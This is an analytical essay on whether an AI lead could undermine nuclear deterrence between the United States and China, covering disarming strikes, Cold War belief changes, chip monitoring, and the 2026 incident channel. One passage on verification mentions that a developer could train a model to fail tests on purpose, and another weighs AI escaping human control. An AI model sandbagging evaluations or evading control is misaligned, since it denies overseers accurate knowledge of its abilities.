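Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which the United States cannot safely invade even though it has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

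AI could make a country better at fighting. But to avoid a contest with a nuclear-armed enemy over who will accept more risk of nuclear war, the country would have to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they were fired or stop them in flight.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines at sea, launchers that move by road, bombers that might already be in the air, and warheads in buried stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real enemy. Fearon therefore sees no way for even AGI to estimate reliably whether the strike would work.

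To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the enemy has 100 mobile launchers and six submarines at sea, each submarine able to destroy several cities. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all of them is only about 27 per cent. If its chance against each submarine is really 80 per cent, which it could not find out in advance, its chance of destroying everything falls to about 10 per cent.

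Decoys are a cheap way to make the attacker's task harder. If a defender with 100 real launchers adds 300 realistic dummies, an attacker with 200 warheads can cover only half of the 400 targets and will probably miss about 50 real launchers. Edward Geist of RAND, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that combining the signals from many sensors into one reliable picture may be more than any computer could manage.

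The defender can also change its forces once it sees the danger:

- Submarines could patrol in large lakes inside their own country, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy hunters cannot follow.
- Missiles could carry their instructions with them and need no radio contact after launch.
- A desperate government could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the enemy's cities.

Worries about American missile defences seem to have encouraged Russia to build Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon thinks building a perfect missile defence would be even harder than carrying out a disarming strike, partly because newer missiles can change course unpredictably. Cyberattacks on command systems would usually work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

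Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons rely on old and fairly simple technology, and that seawater limits how far a submarine's noise can carry usable information. They are less certain than Fearon, and see the American president's sole authority to order a launch as a possible weak point. They also note that a country with AGI might win proxy wars around the world even if nuclear weapons kept its rivals safe from invasion.

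### Whether superintelligence could find a way

Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could use advanced sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and send billions of tiny drones to disable them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no rival could accept the prospect of one country's dominance. Their claim needs less support than Aschenbrenner's, since a rival may refuse to accept a danger it merely cannot rule out.

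The best reply to Fearon is that he can list only the obstacles that people know about. Pruet and colleagues point out that quantum methods for breaking codes and the gene-editing tool CRISPR both came as surprises. They imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030, which would bring a century of progress at the present rate by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol. AI is beginning to help researchers look for materials that could make magnetic submarine detectors more practical, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough when they wrote in February 2026.

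A breakthrough of this kind would also undermine the calculation above, which treats finding each submarine as a separate problem, because a sensor that could find one might find all six.

Fearon answers that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no point in discussing policy. He compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that anyone who believed AGI would have such powers should want to stop all work on it everywhere, because no one could trust even their own government with it. Fearon does accept some limits on AGI, such as that it could not guess the result of a private coin toss better than chance or predict events that depend on a vast number of unseen details.

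Both sides have a point, because the unpredictability of superintelligence is a weak reason to launch a first strike but a strong reason to fear one. An attacker needs to be confident that the strike will work, since a single failure could cost millions of lives, and a method that nobody has tried against a real arsenal may fail in ways that nobody foresaw. A defender has reason to be afraid if it merely suspects that the attacker has found a method that works.

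### Which parts of the belief the evidence reaches

Rivals have usually matched American models within about seven months, despite having fewer chips and much less private money. This weakens the claim that the first country to build a powerful model would be the only one to have it for years. Evidence from recent wars also weakens the claim that better AI would quickly bring victory over another advanced army.

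METR's finding supports the claim that AI accelerates AI research. Kimi K3's failure at the hardest hacking tasks shows that a follower can be a few months behind on average but much further behind in one dangerous skill. For both reasons, a future lead could be larger than those of the past three years.

No present evidence can show whether AI self-improvement would continue until one country was too far ahead for others to catch up, or what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal. Belief in a first-mover advantage depends most on these questions, and a government cannot answer them by testing today's models more carefully. It can test how well its own submarines hide, which would help it judge how much it has to fear from a rival's lead.

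### Fear without the capability

Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely, partly because few leaders would see enough political gain to justify the risk. He thinks it is more likely that each side would come to fear the other's first strike during an intense crisis or the opening days of a war.

Suppose American officials put their chance of disarming China in a first strike at one in ten and would never try it. Chinese officials cannot see that estimate, and after reading that American AI has again beaten theirs at hacking, they might put the chance at one in two. In peacetime they would respond by building decoys and more submarines, but in a crisis over Taiwan they would have time only to disperse their launchers, let junior commanders fire without orders, or fire first.

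Some of the precautions are dangerous. Goldstein and Salib think frightened governments might give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Either would help a country retaliate after a surprise attack, but would also make an accidental war more likely. Some players in Schneider and colleagues' nuclear crisis game made similar choices when they learned that their command network was vulnerable.

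Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, disagree about how the pace of AI affects this fear. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments have to guess at each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage argues, in effect, that speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners and have less time to adjust. The 2026 measurements give some support to both. Changes in the tests alone confused outsiders about who was ahead, and a seven-month gap now covers far more progress than it did two years ago.

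Fearon's remedy does not depend on who is right about this. Each country can make its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy, and can start doing so before a crisis.

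## What has changed leaders' minds and what could do so for AI

A government that has hidden its submarines well may still fear that a rival's AI can find them. Hiding them better will not prevent a war if its leaders still believe the submarines are exposed. Leaders rarely give up such beliefs quickly, but they did in four well-documented cases during the Cold War.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. American intelligence agencies soon predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of these missiles within a few years, many more than the United States. Politicians called this predicted lead the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

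President Eisenhower doubted the prediction. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding the missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the country, and he would not reveal the flights to answer his critics. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As more film came in, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers from between 50 and 100 in June 1961 to between 10 and 25 that September, when the true number was about four.

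The belief in a missile gap lasted nearly four years and ended only after thirteen months of satellite photography. Historians dispute how much credit the photographs deserve compared with Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told British and American intelligence in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. They also disagree about whether Kennedy believed in the gap or found it useful. Air Force analysts, whose service wanted more missiles, held to a higher estimate than the other agencies.

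The corrected estimate of Soviet missiles calmed Washington but alarmed Moscow. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. This showed Khrushchev that the Americans had seen through his boasts. The small size of the Soviet force also made a disarming strike look feasible, and the White House aide Carl Kaysen had already studied one in September in case the Berlin crisis led to war. News of American first-strike planning later helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although the gap they were meant to close did not exist.

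### Khrushchev and Deng on inevitable war

Lenin taught that capitalism made wars inevitable, and Stalin repeated the doctrine in 1952. In February 1956 Khrushchev told the Soviet Communist Party's Twentieth Congress that war was no longer inevitable. His public reason was that the socialist countries had become strong enough to stop the capitalist ones from starting one.

Nuclear weapons seem to have mattered more. Khrushchev later told an Egyptian journalist that after his first full briefing on them, in September 1953, he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. The following spring, leading Soviet physicists warned the government that a war with the new bombs could end life on earth. The prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that such a war would destroy civilisation, but his colleagues, including Khrushchev, made him take it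 back. After pushing Malenkov aside, Khrushchev adopted a milder version of the idea in his speech about two and a half years after the briefing.

Historians therefore argue about whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or only waited until the idea was safe to express. His later conduct also complicates the case, because he threatened the Western powers over Berlin in 1958 and 1961 and sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. A leader who thinks that both sides will avoid war at almost any cost may take more risks, as some governments did in July 1914.

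Mao Zedong told the Chinese to prepare for an early, large and nuclear war, and from 1964 his government moved factories into the mountains of the interior at great expense. Deng Xiaoping abandoned that expectation in stages. In the late 1970s he said that war could be postponed. In June 1985 he told China's top military commission that there would probably be no large-scale war for a fairly long time, and that the army would be cut by a million soldiers. He reasoned that only the United States and the Soviet Union could start a world war, and that neither was ready to.

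Several developments changed Deng's mind. The war that Mao had predicted did not come, China's relations with Washington improved, and the Soviet army became stuck in Afghanistan. Deng also wanted the money for the economy, and in the same speech he asked the army to be patient about new weapons. Historians disagree about whether his change of mind led to the cuts or resulted from the need for them. Either way, the cuts were evidence to foreign governments that China was not planning a major war, since a country planning one is unlikely to dismiss a million soldiers first.

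### Reagan and Soviet fear

Ronald Reagan changed his mind about how much Soviet leaders feared the United States. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in eastern Europe on higher alert. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so afraid of being attacked that his government ought to tell them nobody intended to do so. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests ordinary Russians and Americans shared. He later wrote that he had been surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans".

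This seems at first to be the fastest of the four revisions. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events of that autumn reversed Reagan's policy more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Others point out that Reagan had already begun seeking dialogue early in 1983, and that a frightening television film about nuclear war had depressed him in October.

How much the Soviets feared an attack is also disputed. A secret review for the White House in 1990 concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that Moscow never came close to expecting an attack under cover of Able Archer. If Miles is right, Reagan used a doubtful example to reach a sound general conclusion he had not previously considered,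 that the other side might find him frightening.

Leaders in these cases changed their minds mainly because of their own sources and experience, not a rival's promises. American leaders trusted their own photographs, Khrushchev learned from his own scientists, and Deng watched events for years. The cases are a biased sample, because historians write about leaders who changed their minds. Before 1914, for example, European armies had plenty of evidence about machine guns but mostly kept their doctrines.

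### How leaders read a rival

Robert Jervis explained much of this stubbornness in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People fit new information into what they already believe, so a government that expects hostility will see a concession as a trick. It will also see a rival's behaviour as more planned and centralised than it is. Jervis thought that evidence was especially easy to explain away when it arrived in small pieces, but that the same evidence might change a mind if it came all at once. AI test results come out in small pieces almost every week, so leaders may find them easy to explain away.

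Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, fit Jervis's point about planning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official who sees American companies this way could mistake a product launch for a government decision.

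Keren Yarhi-Milo compared leaders with their intelligence services in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), using British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. The intelligence services judged intentions largely by counting weapons, while leaders relied on their existing beliefs, vivid events and their impressions of the people they met. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter said the invasion had changed his view of Soviet aims more than anything else during his presidency. His view changed within days, while Deng's fear of war took years to fade. Two cases do not establish a rule, but leaders may well become alarmed faster than they are reassured.

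If Yarhi-Milo is right, a report on the gap between American and Chinese models will influence analysts more than presidents. A president is more likely to remember a demonstration or a conversation with the other leader. Such impressions can be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 thinking he could rely on Hitler's word.

### Five beliefs about AI

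The fear of a rival's AI combines several beliefs, and different evidence bears on each of them.

| Belief | What would lower it | What would raise it | Who could produce the evidence | Whether the rival would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead brings dominance | A navy cannot find its own submarines with the best AI available | An AI-designed sensor tracks submarines in sea trials | Each country's armed forces | Only its own trials |
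| The lead lasts | Followers keep matching the leader within months on private tests | The gap widens for a year on an unchanged test | Government testing institutes and independent researchers | Yes for released models, which it can test itself |
| Powerful AI arrives fast | Research speeds up no further although models keep improving | Research speed doubles again within a year | Outside evaluators with access to company data | Doubtful without access of its own |
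| The rival will abuse it | The rival accepts limits that would be costly to break | The rival uses AI to coerce a smaller country | The rival | Costly acts more than words |
| An attack would work at bearable cost | A company loses a data centre in a drill and resumes training elsewhere within days | Sabotage sets back a programme and goes unpunished | The company or government under threat | Partly, since a defender gains by exaggerating |

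Submarine trials would be the most useful of these observations because a government can run them alone and trusts its own results. If the Chinese navy could not find its own submarines using the best open models, it would have reason to worry less, though less reason if it thought unreleased American systems were much better. American trials would have to be handled carefully, because a success would please American officials but terrify Chinese ones if it leaked, as the missile count did in 1961.

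Evidence that sabotage would achieve little has a similar drawback. A company that proves it can move a training run overnight weakens the case for sabotage, but the proof may show an attacker where the spare computers are. The company could instead publish how quickly it recovered from an outage without saying where it moved the run. Rivals would probably doubt the figure unless they had seen the outage themselves, for example in a large site's electricity use.

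A test can show more convincingly that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A developer cannot easily fake the solution to a hard private problem, but it can train a model to fail on purpose or submit a weaker version. If the United States and China tested each other's models, each could believe the other's high scores but not its low ones. Testing would raise a rival's fears more easily than it calmed them, unless inspectors could confirm that they were testing the developer's strongest model.

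### Shared tests and counted chips

Even so, shared tests would have prevented some confusion in 2026, when changes in the tests being used made the American lead seem to shrink and then grow. The two governments could agree to each write half of a set of private tasks and leave the set unchanged for a year. A neutral laboratory could run the tests on released models, and neither country would have to reveal how it trained them.

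The United States and China would find it easier to exchange testing methods than models. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help each side understand the other's results, but it would not let them check those results. Xiao suggests a dialogue on terminology, which could be useful because the two countries use different words for AGI.

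Monitoring computing power addresses the worry that a rival has a secret project. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes the case for it in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, a few companies such as TSMC in Taiwan make them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds essential machinery. Outsiders can also observe the construction and heavy electricity use that large training sites require. Brundage proposes a monitoring system that relies on these facts and is modelled on the agencies that check for nuclear and chemical weapons.

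He sees three weaknesses in it. A company can rent computers in another country, which hides who controls them. Inspectors who know where the chips are may not know what they are being used for. Better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware, so a count of chips gives only a rough idea of ability. China's effort to make its own chips would make this harder, because inspectors would have to learn two supply chains and each country would depend less on the other.

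Chip counts would be weaker evidence than the missile count was in 1961, because a missile launcher is easy to recognise in a photograph, while a data centre might be used to train a superintelligence or to recommend videos. But a government can use satellites to estimate the size of a rival's largest sites without the rival's permission, which is how Washington came to trust the missile count. If no Chinese site were nearly large enough for a leading training run, American officials could discount rumours of a crash programme, at least until someone found a way to train with much less computing power.

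Inspections would also work better if both countries kept their AI secure. Brundage thinks Washington and Beijing may each want the other to protect its strongest models because terrorists or smaller states could end up with stolen ones, just as each wants the other to keep firm control of its nuclear weapons. But security would also help the leader stay ahead, which could confirm the follower's fear that the lead will last.

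### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments planned a meeting on it for September. The September meeting would be the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Even the invitation was open to misreading, as Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

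On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days later both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Their announcements are almost the same, except that the White House text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

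Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they had an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, so this seems to extend the principle to other forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

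These agreements deal mainly with accidents. Xiao adds that a government is more likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack when AI is involved, because AI systems act so fast that there is little time to find out what happened. Suppose a Chinese logistics program malfunctions during a crisis and floods an American port's network with requests. A Chinese official could call to explain before the Pentagon decided that an attack had begun. But if Chinese hackers really were inside other American networks, the call might fail because the Americans would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

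Nobody has said publicly what would justify a call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An official who has to judge during an emergency whether an event is serious enough to report may well decide it is not. The governments could avoid this by agreeing on a few examples in advance and holding a test call every month.

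Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before they face an emergency. Brundage notes that the nuclear hotline is a discouraging precedent, since Washington and Moscow set it up only after the Cuban crisis had shown why they needed one. The 2026 channel, by contrast, predates any AI crisis.

The agreements do much less to change the five beliefs. A hotline will not change the mind of a Chinese leader who thinks that an American lead would mean the end of his government. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on human control. Chinese officials could agree with him and still conclude that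 Washington meant to keep China behind. Regular talks could eventually affect that conclusion if they let each side explain such measures, but chips have so far stayed off the agenda.

### Promises of restraint

The belief that a rival will abuse its lead is the hardest to shift, because it concerns what a government would do with power it does not yet have. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI made that easy. They call this strategy restraint and give two reasons why it is difficult. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A sincere promise by one president also may not bind the next, or even the same president once he has the power.

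A government cannot prove its good intentions just by spending money. A restrained government would spend money to avoid a preventive war, but one that planned to dominate others would spend as much or more, since it has more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. A useful signal must be one that an aggressive government would be much less willing to send than a restrained one.

Suppose Chinese leaders are sure that the United States will get AGI first and think there is a 60 per cent chance that it would use the lead against them. Washington then promises restraint. If a restrained American government would make that promise 90 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 80 per cent of the time, the Chinese estimate should fall only to 57 per cent. If Washington instead accepts a limit that a restrained government would accept 60 per cent of the time and an aggressive one only 20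 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to 33 per cent. A second, independent limit of the same kind would bring it down to 14 per cent.

In the earlier formula for attacks on AI programmes, a cyberattack with an even chance of working was worthwhile only if this estimate was above 25 per cent. One good signal would not lower the estimate enough to prevent the attack, but two would. This agrees with Patell and Guest's view that several measures together might work where none would alone. But an aggressive government able to fake one signal would probably fake the other too, so two signals would lower the estimate by less than this calculation suggests.

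They propose some measures that Washington could take soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes, including covert ones. But even a well-meant law could fail to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. An earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

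Patell and Guest's more ambitious proposals would take some choices away from the United States. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the owner loses if it breaks its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant America might try to capture the chips as it attacked, but it would then have to succeed against two targets at once. Another proposal is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Patell and Guest accept that no American government is likely to agree to these proposals today.

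The difficulty of verification limits nearly all of these proposals. To be sure that American AI could not be used to dominate China, Chinese inspectors would have to confirm that the known systems were safe and that no unknown ones existed. Developers cannot yet reliably make models refuse forbidden requests, and someone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that lead to them.

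Reassurance could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for weapons designed by AI, Chinese officials might take it mainly as a sign that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence that a decisive weapon existed. They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure, as real rivals are, because a government that doubts whether dominance is possible, or whether the Americans would get it first, needs much less reassurance to keep waiting.

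### Whether speed makes the race safer

Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help governments judge each other better. Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, notes that uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba in the early nuclear age. She expects the years before AGI to be similarly dangerous, because states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She argues that reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period, and that governments could then make fewer mistakes by using AGI to work out how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

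Her argument assumes that governments could see each other's test results and roughly how much computing power each used, even if the details stayed secret. She concedes that this openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. She suggests that governments open up in small steps that each side can check.

Brundage thinks competition would destroy the openness she relies on. Leading companies already say they may relax their safeguards if others do, and they have cut the time for outside testing from months to days or weeks. He also worries about wars that begin when automated systems respond to each other before anyone can intervene. During the Cold War, the two sides had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and to get used to talking to each other. With AI, the balance could change within weeks, or leaders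 could think it had.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027. If the uncertain period lasts 30 years, shortening it could remove a decade of danger. If only a year or two is left, there is little to shorten, and governments have much less time to learn.

Developments since they wrote in 2025 mostly favour Brundage. When METR measured faster research at Anthropic, the company withheld much of the evidence because it might help competitors, so faster research made the company less open. Faster progress also makes evidence go out of date sooner. In the missile gap, the corrected estimate came thirteen months after the first satellite film. At the pace METR measured in late 2026, the tasks that AI can complete would become about twelve times longer in that time.

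Kreps is still right that a slow race is not safe if it is secret. Two governments that hid their progress for ten years would have that long to imagine the worst about each other. Her proposal for small, checkable disclosures does not depend on faster AI development, and Brundage wants similar steps, such as joint safety research, laboratory visits and advance notice of major models. They disagree over whether Washington should count acceleration as a safety measure, and the evidence for doing so is weak.

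### Telling leaders how powerful AI may be

Most people who warn governments about advanced AI hope to make them more careful. But a leader who learns that AI could be decisive also learns that a rival's could be, and may find an attack more tempting, as Clark feared.

Khrushchev's 1953 briefing had a calming effect because he learned how terrible a nuclear war would be. Both sides had nuclear weapons, so more powerful ones would make a war worse for both. A leader briefed on superintelligence mainly learns how terrible it would be to lose the race. That makes waiting seem more dangerous without making a covert attack seem any more dangerous.

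Advisers who tell a government how powerful its rival's AI will be, but not how well the rival's programme would survive an attack, could make war more likely, even if everything they say is true. In the earlier examples of attacks on AI programmes, a government that expected AI to be decisive launched a cyberattack if the attack had an even chance of working, but waited if the rival had good backups.

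Warnings that AI might escape human control can persuade two rivals to hold back together, since neither would gain from winning, but they can also give a government a reason to attack. Suppose a government values everything in dispute with its rival at 1, and counts an AI escaping control as a loss of 10, the same as a nuclear war. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that its rival's project will escape control, the expected loss is 1. An attack with an even chance of preventing the escape would be worth 0.5, even if the government fully trusted its rival's intentions. This reason to attack is much weaker if the government is running the same risk at home, because sabotaging its rival would leave its own project going. Leaders who hear the warning therefore also need to hear that both projects could stop, and how each side could check that the other had.

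Companies seeking money or looser rules already tell leaders that AI will be decisive, so withholding the idea would not keep leaders from hearing it. A leader who first takes it seriously during a crisis has little time to question it. It would be safer for leaders to hear it in peacetime from people who don't stand to profit from it, along with evidence on how quickly rivals catch up.

Robert Johnson's 1964 advice on the Chinese bomb covered both how much the weapon would change and how little bombing would achieve. He could base his view of bombing on what was known about reactors and air strikes. An adviser writing about an AI programme in 2026 would have to admit that nobody knows how long a rival would take to recover from an attack.
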